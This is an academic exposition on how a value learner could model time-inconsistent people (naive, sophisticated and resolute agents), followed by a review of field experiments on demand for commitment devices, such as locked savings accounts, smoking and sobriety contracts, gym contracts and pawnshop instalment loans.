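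Having more coupons can make a sophisticated agent less willing to use one today. Suppose three successive films are worth 6, 11 and 21, and β is again 1/2. With one coupon, the agent sees the first film, worth 6, because it would otherwise use the coupon on the second, which it now values at only 11/2 = 5.5. With two coupons, it skips the first film. If it saw the first, it would use its other coupon on the second, for a total value of 6 + 11/2 = 11.5. If it waits, it will see the last two, which it now values at (11 + 21)/2 = 16.

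The agent may also accept a bad outcome to avoid a temptation, much as a dieter might take a longer route home to avoid a donut shop. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a task brings no reward and a later cost of 1 if done in the first period, an immediate reward of 5 and a later cost of 8 in the second, and a reward of 1 at no cost in the third. A sophisticated agent with a β of 1/2 does the task in the first period because it knows it could not resist doing it in the second. No time-consistent person would choose the first period over the third, so a learner that assumes time consistency must infer the wrong payoffs or treat the choice as an error.

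### When several policies are sophisticated

Backward induction gives a single answer only if no self is ever indifferent between two actions. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1. The agent can stop at the start and receive 1/2, or continue and then choose between 1 at once and 2 a step later. When it makes that choice, both options are worth 1 to it. At the start, they are worth 1/2 and 2/3, so the first self cares how the second breaks the tie.

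Continuing can have different values under policies that both fit the definition of sophistication. One policy is to continue and then wait for the 2, which makes continuing worth 2/3. Another is to take the 1 if the agent ever continues. Continuing is then worth 1/2, the same as stopping, so the agent may as well stop.

If the agent mixes the two policies equally at each choice, continuing is worth the average of 1/2 and 2/3, which is 7/12. Stopping is worth only 1/2, yet the agent stops half the time, so the mixture is not sophisticated. Exponential discounters don't have this problem, because when a later self is indifferent between two outcomes, the earlier selves are too.

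A value learner needs one policy for each reward function, so Skalse and Abate define a "canonical" sophisticated policy that chooses between tied actions with equal probability. They prove that every task of limited length has exactly one such policy. In the example, the canonical agent always continues. O'Donoghue and Rabin use a different convention, in which people do the task whenever they are indifferent. Exact ties are rare when payoffs can take any value, so the choice of convention should seldom matter much. But a learner that assumes the canonical policy would treat the agent that stops as mistaken, even though that agent is fully sophisticated.

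The Boltzmann version of this model adds random errors, but the agent values its actions as if it would make no errors later. So even this "sophisticated" agent slightly mispredicts its own behaviour.

Tasks without a fixed limit raise another difficulty. In a second example from Skalse and Abate, also with k = 1, an agent can take a treat worth 1 and then, with a probability of 99 per cent, face the same choice again two steps later, or it can leave for a reward of 100 so distant that it is worth only 3.33 now. If the agent expects to take the treat every time, taking it is worth 3.01 in total, so it should leave. If it expects to leave next time, taking the treat first is worth about 4.1 in total, so it should stay. An agent that expected to follow either plan every time would therefore do better by departing from it now. Skalse and Abate prove that such tasks still have a sophisticated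 policy that depends only on the current situation, but here that policy has to choose at random. A learner could easily mistake this deliberate randomness for noise.

If the game has no last period, several equilibria can exist even without ties. Laibson found many in a savings problem of this kind, some better than others for every self. For instance, a self might save because it expects that one lapse would lead later selves to give up saving. He sees this as a possible model of willpower, but has no settled way to say which equilibrium a person will follow. A learner may therefore be unable to predict what someone will do just from the assumption that they are sophisticated.

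### How much foresight the account demands

The sophisticated account does not require people to consciously solve games against their future selves. A person can follow the newspaper advice that Laibson quotes, to move a set amount out of the bank each month before spending it, without calculating an equilibrium. The standard model does not require conscious calculation either, but an exponential discounter who behaves optimally must also take account of every situation that might follow, and backward induction is the usual way to do so. The objection that real people do not do such computations therefore applies almost equally to both models.

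The assumption of self-knowledge is harder to defend. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a sophisticated agent must know its own bias and understand that its later selves will be just as sophisticated. On the first Saturday of the film example, the agent must predict what it would do on the second, which depends on what it would then predict about the third.

A modest error breaks this chain, as it did with the report. An agent with a β̂ of 0.6 still expects to give in on the third Saturday and goes to the first film. An agent with a β̂ of 0.62 expects to hold out, because 0.62 × 13 = 8.06, so it waits twice and sees the third film, as the naive agent does.

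People can also overestimate their bias. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) notes that Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan also studied agents that do this, a case O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of partial naivete leaves out. Some people do seem too pessimistic, as in Le Yaouanq's experiment on forgetting.

O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against taking the film result too literally. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, the same backward reasoning rules out cooperation from the first round. A little uncertainty about the other player can restore cooperation for most of the game. They suspect that uncertainty could also help a sophisticated person hold out, but they see two problems. The person might still give in well before the end. Also, holding out today can encourage a later self only if that self is unsure of its own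 β, and a fully sophisticated self knows its β.

Sometimes the amount of foresight makes no difference to behaviour. The online chapter *Sophisticated present bias* gives an example in which two agents, both with β and δ at 0.95, choose between $100 next week and $110 in two weeks, and can change their minds next week. The naive agent expects to wait for the $110 and the sophisticated one expects to take the $100, but both take the $100.

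O'Donoghue and Rabin think that the more perverse behaviour foresight can produce is probably rare. One reason to agree is that it requires more steps of prediction. Someone who doesn't join a gym because they know they wouldn't go needs to make only one prediction about themselves. Someone who settles for the worst of four films must also predict their own later predictions, so a learner should require much stronger evidence before it attributes a choice to this kind of reasoning.

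## The resolute account: people make a plan and hold to it

A sophisticated person treats their later choices as facts to plan around, so they may give up a plan that would have suited them better. On the resolute account, the person also expects their preferences to change, but makes the best plan anyway and carries it out.

### The potential addict

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* compares the three types using an example from the economist Peter Hammond (1976) in which each type chooses differently. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They can take it while it is harmless and then stop (outcome a), become an addict (b), or never start (c). Before starting, they prefer a to c and c to b. Once they have started, they prefer b to a.

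A naive person starts, intending to stop, but continues and ends up with b. A sophisticated person predicts that they would continue, concludes that they can't get a, and chooses c. A resolute person starts, stops in time and gets a, although by then they would rather continue.

Resoluteness is less plausible here than in the gym example, because addiction may remove the ability to stop. *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen, 1993) distinguishes two readings of the story of Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast before he hears the Sirens. On one reading, the song overpowers his will, which McClennen compares to the effect of a physically addictive drug. On the other, Ulysses can still reason and choose, but his preferences have changed. McClennen deals only with the second case. So resoluteness can secure outcome a only if the drug changes the person's preferences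 but leaves them able to stop.

### The principle that resolute people reject

Naive and sophisticated people both obey a principle that McClennen calls separability. It requires someone with a plan to make the same choice between stopping and continuing that they would make if they had no plan. A resolute person violates separability because they stop when they planned to, even if they would continue without a plan.

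McClennen argues that accepting separability leaves a person worse off, because they cannot coordinate with their future self and can only adjust to what that self will do. They must either settle for c or use some arrangement that forces them to stop. He calls such arrangements second best because they use up resources and reduce freedom and flexibility.

Separability disadvantages sophisticated people in another way, which Lotito describes. Suppose a clinic listed the three plans and carried out in full whichever one a person chose at the start. A sophisticated person would choose a from the list but c when choosing step by step. A resolute person would get a either way. A naive person would choose a from the list but end up with b when choosing step by step. All three people would therefore show the same initial preference when choosing from the list, but their step-by-step choices would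 distinguish them.

Reversals of this kind do not require discounting. The economist Mark Machina (1989) reached a position close to McClennen's by studying gambles. Lotito illustrates the problem with a person who prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Suppose this person has a 66 per cent chance of getting nothing and a 34 per cent chance of getting to choose between the first two options. In advance, they prefer a plan to gamble, because it gives them a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 overall (34 per cent of 33/34). But if they get to choose, they prefer the certain money.

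Machina answers that a risk the person has already run still counts. Someone who gets to choose has escaped a 66 per cent chance of nothing, but should still include it in the comparison. They should therefore compare a 33 per cent chance with a 34 per cent chance and gamble as planned. Lotito treats Machina's and McClennen's agents as the same kind because both keep the plan. The two agents differ for a value learner, because Machina's does what it prefers at the time, given what it has been through, while McClennen's does something it would rather not do.

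### Is it rational to keep the plan?

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier defend resoluteness as a norm of rationality, but a value learner needs a description of how people actually behave. People might keep plans without good reason or abandon plans that it would be rational to keep, and only evidence about behaviour, such as experiments that sort people into types, can show how common either is. The argument about the norm still matters to a modeller, because if a person has no reason to keep a plan they now dislike, someone who does keep it probably has a motive that the model has left out.

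Verbeek (2007) states the orthodox objection that a rational person satisfies their strongest preference at the time of action, so Ulysses would be rational to give in to the Sirens. A past plan that no longer serves his preferences gives him no reason to sail on. The social theorist Jon Elster doubts that people can rationally resist in such cases and recommends commitment devices instead.

Gauthier replied in 1994 that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve a person's preferences, and call an action rational if the best way recommends it. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) tests this on someone deciding whether to watch television during a coffee break. Beforehand, the person prefers one episode to none, and none to two. After the first episode, they prefer two to one, and still prefer one to none. A sophisticated person watches nothing,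 even though they always prefer one episode to none.

Gauthier's rule is to keep a resolution unless keeping it is worse than never having made it. Without a resolution, the person would have watched nothing. Keeping it means watching one episode, which they still prefer to none, so they should stop after one. In Hammond's example, the person should stop taking the drug under this rule only if they still prefer a to c when the time comes to stop, and Hammond does not specify whether they do.

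However, by the second episode the person's standard for judging ways of deliberating has changed too, so a rule that allowed two episodes would now suit them better. In 1997 Gauthier appealed to the person's preferences about similar future choices, since someone tempted today may still want to watch only one episode tomorrow. But a rule that made an exception only for today would suit the tempted person even better.

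McClennen defends resoluteness by arguing that it benefits the person at every moment. The viewer watches one episode if resolute and none if sophisticated, and they prefer one to none before, during and after the break. He likens this to cooperation between people, who each do their part because everyone gains.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* raises two objections to the comparison. The tempted self never agreed to the plan if it is a separate agent, and if it is the same person, that person has changed their mind. A farmer who has promised to help a neighbour with the harvest has no reason to insist on helping once the neighbour no longer wants help. Likewise, the tempted viewer seems to have no reason to serve a preference they have dropped.

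Gauthier and McClennen's view also has a consequence that many people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make them ill for a day. They would receive the money before they were due to drink, and could keep it without drinking. A person who expects to change their mind cannot form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that a rational person would form it, collect the money and then drink the toxin.

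These objections assume that a person's preferences at each moment decide what is rational at that moment. *Resolution and Resolve* criticises philosophers for adopting this assumption from economics without examining it. One alternative is that a passing preference can misrepresent what a person wants. The viewer may have wanted to finish their work all along but lost sight of this for twenty minutes. Stopping after one episode is then rational simply because it gets them what they want, so no special theory of resolutions is needed. But this explanation holds only if the underlying desire is stable, and behaviour alone will rarely show whether it is. It also leaves open whether the first plan has moral authority over the later preference.

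### What might hold people to their plans

Tempted people may often avoid the fresh comparison of options that the orthodox objection assumes they make. The philosopher Richard Holton describes resolutions as intentions formed to withstand inclinations that people expect to have later, and he explains willpower largely as the ability not to reconsider a resolution. Someone who has resolved to exercise would then walk into the gym without asking whether going home looks better. This mechanism adds no new reward or penalty, so it fits the resolute model well.

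This account does not cover people who reopen the question. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) considers someone who has a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner because a second spoils the evening's work. During dinner, they come to value a second glass more highly, just this once. Bratman thinks plans deserve some stability because people use them to coordinate their own actions over time and with others. He also thinks a present preference normally overrides a plan, since obeying the plan regardless would be "policy worship".

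He thinks temptation is different because the person knows they would regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. People who make plans normally identify with how they will see things later, so the passing preference can lose its authority. He also argues that a general policy represents where someone stands better than a preference about one glass on one evening, because the policy organises their life over time.

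A modeller could represent regret in two ways. The first treats the regret a person expects to feel tomorrow as a negative future reward, discounted like any other, so the person is a sophisticated agent with an extra penalty. In the second, which follows Bratman's argument, expected regret disqualifies the preference the person has while tempted. The person refuses the second glass in both models, but a learner would infer different rewards depending on which model it assumed.

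In the psychiatrist George Ainslie's theory, personal rules change a person's incentives because people come to see each choice as a precedent. Someone who skips the gym today takes it as a sign that they will skip it next time too, so today's choice puts the whole series of visits at stake.

A version of the gym example shows how strong this can be. Suppose β is 1/2 and δ is 1, so that exercising is again worth −1 at the gym door and the person would rather go home. Seen from today, each later session is worth (30 − 16)/2 = 7. If skipping today would reduce the chance of exercising on just one later occasion by more than 1/7, the person exercises today. They are still acting on their preference of the moment, because they prefer to exercise once they count the later session. This person is sophisticated and has a further reason to exercise today, which is the effect on later sessions.

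The theory still has to explain why one lapse makes another more likely, since a fully sophisticated person already knows their own β and would learn nothing about it from a lapse. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) therefore assume that people are unsure how much willpower they have and do not accurately remember why they acted as they did. People then judge themselves by their past actions, so a lapse damages their confidence, and the fear of that damage helps them resist temptation.

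In this model, people with more confidence in their willpower control themselves better, even if their actual preferences are the same. Self-control is also stronger when the same temptation will return and when people are more likely to be reminded of their lapses. This gives a way to tell people who fear setting a precedent from resolute ones. If the temptation won't return, or people are sure to forget the lapse, giving in sets no precedent. We should then expect those who fear a precedent to give in and resolute people to keep to their plan.

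Personal rules can also be too strict. Bénabou and Tirole show that people who fear looking weak to themselves may treat even trivial choices as tests, and may work or save compulsively. They can behave as if they gave the future too much weight, although their underlying bias is towards the present. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson (2002) in which about a quarter of participants chose a luxury prize, such as a massage, over cash of equal or greater value. When the prize was credit for groceries, 92 per cent took the cash. Those who chose the luxury said they would have spent the money on something sensible, such as rent. A learner that took every kept rule as a sign of what the person wants would miss that some rules are too strict.

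Many people seem to rely on such rules. Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey in which 37 per cent of respondents set themselves a detailed spending budget, and 45 per cent of those thought their spending would "rise a great deal" without it. This shows that people believe their budgets restrain them, but not what makes the budgets work. Bénabou and Tirole knew of no study that had tested their explanation directly. They did find support in an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001), which tested the closely related idea that people resist temptation because they fear giving in again later. *Intertemporal bargaining in habit* (2017) suggests that controlled experiments on the will are difficult because the will is recursive, in that each choice depends on a forecast of later choices, which itself depends on the current choice.

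Some people who appear to keep a plan may not have one. In a criticism reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman describe someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never makes the difference, but too many will leave the memo unfinished. The person only needs to stop in reasonable time, and need not have decided beforehand when to stop. Someone who sees only the finished memo might wrongly conclude that they had made a resolution.

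### The right action depends on elapsed time

A learner that assumes resoluteness needs a rule for what a resolute agent does at each step. Let d(t) be the weight that the agent gives, at the start, to a reward t steps away. The value of an action a in situation s after t steps is then

Qᴿ(s, t, a) = E[d(t)·R(s, a, s′) + max_π Vₜ₊₁(π, s′)]

where s′ and V have the same meaning as in the naive agent's formula. In the gym example, exercising after joining keeps the value of 2 that it had in the original plan, so the agent exercises.

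Skalse and Abate's printed formula leaves out the factor d(t). This must be a mistake, because without the factor exercising would be worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 and the agent would go home, which contradicts their account of the example. In the Boltzmann version of the model, the factor has the side effect of shrinking all the values as time passes, so an agent with a fixed α makes more random errors the longer ago it planned. Dividing by d(t) would prevent this without changing which action is best.

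Unlike the naive and sophisticated formulas, the resolute formula includes the elapsed time t. Skalse and Abate show why with an agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and must choose between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. Half the time the agent starts at this choice, and half the time it starts two steps earlier and has to travel there.

If the agent starts at the choice, the options are worth 2 and 3/2 to it, so it takes the 2. If it starts two steps earlier, they are worth 2/3 and 3/4 at that point, so it plans to wait for the 3 and does. No policy that depends only on the current situation can produce both choices. Naive and sophisticated agents take the 2 in both cases.

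A learner that ignored the history would see the agent take the 2 half the time and the 3 half the time, and would probably conclude that the agent was nearly indifferent, even though it has a definite preference each time. Adding a clock to the description of the situation solves the problem if the learner knows when the clock started.

### When does a plan begin?

A formal task specifies its first step, but a human life has no obvious one. Someone arriving at the gym might be following a plan they made at the door, on New Year's Eve or in their twenties, and the resolute model gives different results for each.

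A resolute agent's choice between a reward of 2 now and 3 one step later depends on when it made its plan. It waits for the 3 if it planned more than one step ahead, and takes the 2 if it planned on the spot. Someone who takes the smaller reward could therefore be a resolute person who has only just started planning.

Assuming that people made their plans very early makes them look extremely patient. Suppose k is 1 per day and the plan dates from birth. At the age of thirty, about 10,950 days later, a reward a year away has only about 3 per cent less weight than a reward today. A person with the same k who plans afresh today gives tomorrow's reward half the weight of today's. Nobody makes a plan for life at birth, but any later starting date also needs to be justified.

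A resolute agent who makes a new plan at every step, discounting from that moment, becomes a naive one. People who make a new plan every Monday or every January fall between the two. They are resolute within the week or year but naive from one to the next, so a modeller who calls someone resolute must also specify how often that person makes a new plan.

New information makes it harder to hold to a plan. McClennen separates changing a plan because one has learned something from changing it only because time has passed, and his argument concerns only the second. An agent's first plan in a formal task can cover everything that might happen, but real plans leave most things out, so people have to revise them. A gym member who injures a knee needs a new plan, and can weigh its costs and benefits either as they would have at the outset or as they do today. If they use today's weights, the new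 plan can give in to the preference they meant to resist, even though the injury was a good reason to revise the old one.

People sometimes mark the start of a plan, by announcing a resolution or signing up for a course, and a learner could use those dates. For most plans, though, the learner would have to infer the start date from the same behaviour it uses to infer the rewards.

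## Whether people pay to bind themselves

Only people who foresee their own reversals have a reason to pay for a commitment device, so economists have treated demand for these devices as the main test of sophistication. They offer a device to a group and record take-up, the share who accept. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, count 33 such studies, nearly all from the preceding ten years.

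In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) conclude that choices alone do not show why people accept an arrangement that limits their options, so researchers have to find out their reasons. They tried to define a commitment device in one line but could not, because people can enter the same arrangement for different reasons. Someone who buys one candy bar instead of a box may be trying to limit what they eat, or may want only one. A woman who locks away her savings may be guarding against her own temptation or against her husband's.

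### Savings, smoking and alcohol

The best-known experiment took place at a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered 710 of them an account that locked their deposits until they reached a date or a balance they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so clients who didn't need the lock had no financial reason to open it. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened one.

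In the survey, everyone had chosen between 200 pesos today and 300 pesos in a month, and later between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27 per cent were less patient about the immediate choice than about the distant one, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. Women who answered this way were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. About 20 per cent of clients were more patient about the immediate choice, and their answers did not predict whether they opened the account.

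The sophisticated account predicts this link, but the evidence for it is weak. The result for women barely passed a lenient test of statistical significance, and the difference for men could be due to chance. Similar questions about rice and ice cream did not reliably predict take-up. The lock may also have protected money from relatives. Single women were at least as likely as married women to open the account, which is evidence against the idea that women were protecting money from their husbands, but most single women in the Philippines live with their extended families.

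After a year, the clients who had received the offer had added 411 pesos (about $8) more to their savings at the bank than the control group, or about 80 per cent of their earlier savings. Half of those who opened accounts made no deposit after the first, and only six of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it. But the chosen date had passed on 110 accounts, and the owners of 109 renewed the lock instead of taking the money out.

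The same bank later offered smokers a contract that is harder to explain by family pressure. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes how smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money, without interest, if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Eleven per cent of the smokers offered the contract signed it, and they put in an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income.

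The offer helped people quit. In a surprise test a year after the start, when no money depended on the result, between 9 and 15 per cent of the control group passed. The rate was between 3 and 6 percentage points higher among smokers who had received the offer. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who missed the test. Part of the effect may come from social pressure, because a bank employee visited most clients every week to collect deposits.

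Two thirds of the smokers who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Giné and colleagues give two possible explanations. The smokers may have been partially naive and overestimated how much the contract would help them. Or they may have known they would probably fail but thought a better chance of quitting was worth the money. Those who failed had deposited less than those who passed, which fits either explanation.

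Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, for three weeks. Most of the drivers were willing to give up substantial sums to have their payments depend on staying sober. When Schilbach assigned the sobriety payments at random, they reduced daytime drinking but left total drinking unchanged. They did not measurably raise earnings, but greater sobriety raised savings by 50 per cent.

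### Free and costly commitment

Schilbach's drivers gave up money, whereas the Philippine savers gave up only access to their money. Losing access need not hurt someone who keeps to their savings plan. Naive people expect to keep to their plans, so they see no loss in accepting such a device and may do so because a visitor from the bank suggests it. If even people who keep to their plans must pay for the device, only someone who expects to need it has a reason to accept.

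Demand for commitment usually falls when it has a price. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reviews earlier experiments and reports take-up among Schilbach's drivers of 49 per cent when commitment was free and 32 per cent when it was costly. The drivers chose more than once, which may explain how a majority could give up money even though fewer did so on average. In a laboratory experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 59 per cent of participants accepted a free restriction on their later choices, but few would pay even a small price for it. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) finds that people rarely pay much to restrict their own options, and names Schilbach's study as an exception. The drivers are therefore the best evidence here that some people foresee their own reversals well enough to pay to guard against them.

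Take-up also varies with whose money is at risk. In the contracts with penalties that Carrera and colleagues tabulate, average take-up is 22 per cent when participants stake their own money and 47 per cent when they stake money from the experimenters. Individual rates range from 11 per cent for the smokers to 73 per cent for students who set their own deadlines. The two averages come from different people facing different temptations, so the source of the money may explain only part of the gap.

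One experiment with free commitment gives better evidence than most because it varied how strict the commitment was. *Self Control and Commitment* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2015) asked participants to divide money between an ordinary account and one that restricted withdrawals. When both accounts paid the same interest, the strictest version of the restricted account attracted the largest share. A sophisticated person may well prefer the strictest version, but someone who merely wanted to please the experimenters would have no obvious reason to. A naive person who expected never to withdraw early would not care how strict the restrictions were.

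### The gym experiment

Carrera and colleagues offered commitments to 1,248 members of a gym in a large Midwestern US city. In one question, participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Other questions set the threshold at 8 or 16 visits. A random draw decided which answer would take effect, so any answer could matter. The conditional payment could never be worth more than the certain one, so a participant interested only in money would take the certain $80.

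Many participants chose the conditional payment. When Carrera and colleagues gave some participants the 12-visit contract at random, it added about 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it. In most earlier studies, researchers stopped at results like these and took them as evidence of sophistication. Carrera and colleagues also offered participants $80 for going to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times.

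| Threshold over four weeks | Chose the contract to go at least this often | Chose the contract to go less often than this | Share of the first group who also chose the second contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

No single goal explains why someone would accept both a penalty for going to the gym too little and a penalty for going too much. If the two choices had been unrelated, about 31 per cent of those who chose the 12-visit contract would also have chosen its opposite. In fact 43 per cent did, so people who accepted one contract were more likely to accept the other.

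Participants do not seem to have misread the questions. The instructions underlined the difference between the contracts, and participants who expected to visit often thought they were more likely to meet a "more visits" target and less likely to meet a "fewer visits" one. Excluding everyone who failed an attention or comprehension check reduced demand for the "fewer visits" contracts only from 31 to 30 per cent.

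To find out whether the people who wanted commitment were those who saw a need for it, Carrera and colleagues measured this perceived need separately, by asking participants what they would pay for a reward of a few dollars per gym visit. Someone who expects to go 8 times and is happy with that should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. Someone who also expects to go 8 times but wishes they would go more should value it at more than $8, because the reward will also get them to go more often. The excess measures how much they want to change their own behaviour.

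Participants offered $1 per visit expected to earn about $13 but valued the reward at $18.30. Some of the difference may reflect a liking for rewards in general, so Carrera and colleagues left out the first dollar. The remaining evidence implied that participants would pay an average of $1.78 for each extra future visit, so on average they saw a problem with their self-control.

But this only weakly predicted who accepted the contracts. Participants whose excess was one standard deviation higher were only about 3 percentage points more likely to accept a contract to go more often. Those who most overestimated their future attendance were also slightly more likely to accept, though they should have been less likely to if take-up measured foresight.

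In a second test, a randomly chosen half of the participants first saw a graph of their past visits. In the later rounds, they also learned that earlier participants had overestimated their own attendance by about one visit a week. Together, the graph and this fact roughly tripled the average amount by which participants valued the rewards above what they expected to earn, so they had become more aware of their time inconsistency. They also lowered take-up of the contracts to go more often by 8 percentage points, from about 52 per cent.

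Carrera and colleagues then fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to participants' forecasts, their visits and what they would pay for rewards. They estimate an average β of 0.55 and an average β̂ of 0.84, so participants were partially naive. Among those who wanted the 12-visit contract, the estimates were 0.50 and 0.81, close to the overall averages. The fuller information lowered β̂ to 0.78, compared with 0.86 among people who received no information, but β was the same in both groups. We would expect this if the information taught people about their bias without changing it.

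### Why take-up can be noise

Random errors can produce apparent demand for commitment even if nobody is biased in favour of accepting. Carrera and colleagues give an example in which 5 per cent of people want an option and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly. In that case, 4.5 per cent of people accept the option because they want it and 9.5 per cent accept it by mistake. Total take-up is 14 per cent, and fewer than a third of those who accept want the option.

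Such errors are likely because commitment contracts are hard to value. People have to estimate how often they would meet the target with and without the contract. Some people also like to say yes, or assume that an institution would not offer something worthless. People most prone to these influences will accept both contracts to do more of something and contracts to do less of it, as happened at the gym.

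Asking people how much they would pay avoids much of this problem. Some name too high a price and others too low, but these errors cancel out in the average if they are not biased in either direction. Individual estimates still contain the errors. At the gym, a third of them implied a wish to exercise less, which Carrera and colleagues attribute mostly to error. A value learner could therefore use the average as a starting assumption about people in general, but it could learn little about one person from that person's answer.

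How much these findings weaken the other experiments depends on how each experiment made its offer. The gym contracts were free and offered once, and the $80 was the experimenters' money. Only eight of the 33 studies that Carrera and colleagues review discuss such sources of error in any depth. The Philippine savings account was also free and offered once. Half of its clients never made a second deposit, and many of them may have accepted the offer without much thought.

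Repeated offers seem to give better evidence. In Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan's experiment with data-entry workers, take-up of the contracts correlated with signs of time inconsistency only after the workers had repeated experience with them. Schilbach's drivers also chose more than once, and some gave up money each time. Mistakes probably explain less of their behaviour, although nobody tested this by offering them a contract to drink more.

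### Why a sophisticated person might decline

Errors can make commitment look more popular than it is, but uncertainty and expense can also lead a person who needs it to turn it down. Laibson shows this with a task that a person has to do once. Each day, the effort of doing it has a cost between $0 and $40, with every amount equally likely, and the person learns that cost only on the day. Each day of delay loses them $5, and their β is 0.7. They can commit in advance to doing the task on the first day or leave the choice to their later selves.

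Without a commitment, a sophisticated person predicts that they will wait until a day when the task costs less than about $14.70. They will sometimes put it off when they should not, but also avoid the worst days. Their average total cost, including effort and delay, is about $16. The commitment would make them do the task on day one however busy they are, which costs $20 on average. So they decline it, even though it is free and they know that they procrastinate.

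Commitment becomes worthwhile if delay is more expensive. When each day of delay costs $15, a sophisticated person expects an average total cost of $21.31 without a commitment, so committing saves them $1.31. But Laibson guesses that setting up such a contract would cost about $5 in money and trouble, which would eliminate demand for it in this case.

Naivete reduces the demand for commitment further. At $15 a day, a person with a β̂ of 0.85 expects a total cost of $20.04 without a commitment, so they think committing would save them 4 cents. A completely naive person expects $19.64, so they think committing would cost them 36 cents. All three people procrastinate to some degree, but none of them would pay even a small price to commit.

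Laibson calls commitment a "hothouse flower" that survives only under special conditions. Consistent with this, he finds very little commitment on the market that did not involve behavioural economists or their students. One company that sells it, stickK, was founded by two academics and a graduate student. Laibson acknowledges that his result depends on the costs he chose, and he can construct reasonable examples in which people do commit. But if a sophisticated person would decline commitment in some realistic cases, low demand does not show that people are naive.

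Carrera and colleagues add that a contract with a penalty can put off the people who understand themselves best. Someone who knows they often skip the gym expects to pay the penalty often. If the difficulty of going is uncertain enough, a person with a lower β̂ therefore values the contract less. This may be why participants wanted the contracts less once they learned how much they overestimated their attendance.

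### Commitments that are too weak

Another possible explanation for the failures among the smokers and savers is that people know they need help but underestimate how much. John tested this at a different bank on Mindanao. She surveyed 913 people and offered half of them an account with fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. Clients chose how much they would forfeit to charity if they missed the deposits.

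A partially naive person might choose a penalty too small to make them save. Suppose a deposit costs 10 in spending today and is worth 12 later. With a β of 0.6, the later benefit counts as 7.2 when the deposit is due, so the person will make the deposit only if the immediate penalty for skipping it is at least 2.8. If their β̂ is 0.8, they expect the benefit to count as 9.6 and think a penalty of 0.4 would be enough. They sign a contract with a penalty of 1, do not make the deposit, and lose the 1. A completely naive person would not sign, because they expect to save without help. A sophisticated person would ask for a penalty of at least 2.8, or refuse to sign if bad luck might force them to pay it.

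In John's experiment, 27 per cent of clients who received the offer signed, and 55 per cent of those defaulted, losing between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. The offer still raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, almost three times the effect of an account that only restricted withdrawals.

Bad luck does not easily explain the defaults. Setbacks such as an illness or a slow month would interrupt plans at various points, but most clients either stopped right after the first deposit or completed the whole plan. John also measured how well people understood their bias by combining their answers to questions about money now and later with their answers to questions about temptation. Among people who were equally time-inconsistent, those who understood their bias better were less likely to sign. If they did sign, they chose higher penalties and were less likely to default.

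John considers other explanations, including optimism about future income, household conflict and persuasion by the bank's marketers. Her measure of sophistication is indirect, and her results are correlations. But partial naivete accounts for all the results together, and complete naivete does not explain why anyone chose a penalty.

High failure rates are common in these experiments, including those where the average effect was good:

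| Study | Commitment | Take-up | Share of takers who did not follow through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | Locked savings | 28% | 50% made no second deposit |
| Giné and colleagues | Deposit lost unless the smoker quits | 11% | 66% |
| Schilbach | Payment only if sober | 49% if free, 32% if costly | 37% |
| John | Regular deposits with a penalty | 27% | 55% |
| Carrera and colleagues | $80 only for 12 or more gym visits | 49% | 35% |

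A smoker might reasonably pay for a one-in-three chance of quitting, so failing does not by itself prove that someone misjudged the contract. The timing of the failures in John's study is better evidence of misjudgment, because people who stopped right after the first deposit had hardly tried the plan they had paid to commit to.

### Borrowers who refuse a contract that would help them

The experiments so far provide little evidence about people who refuse commitment. Laibson's argument implies that some of them are right to refuse. To test this, researchers have to observe what happens when people who would refuse a contract receive it anyway. DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, with about 4,500 clients of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City.

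A pawnshop client borrows against an object such as gold jewellery. Under the standard contract, the client can repay at any time within three months. A client who has not repaid in full by then loses the object and any payments already made. DiTraglia and colleagues randomly assigned clients to three groups. The first had the standard contract. The second had to repay in three monthly instalments, with a late fee of 2 per cent of the instalment. The third could choose between the two contracts at no charge.

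Only 11 per cent of clients who could choose to pay in instalments did so. Yet clients who had to pay in instalments were 7.7 percentage points less likely to default, and their borrowing cost 19 per cent less on average.

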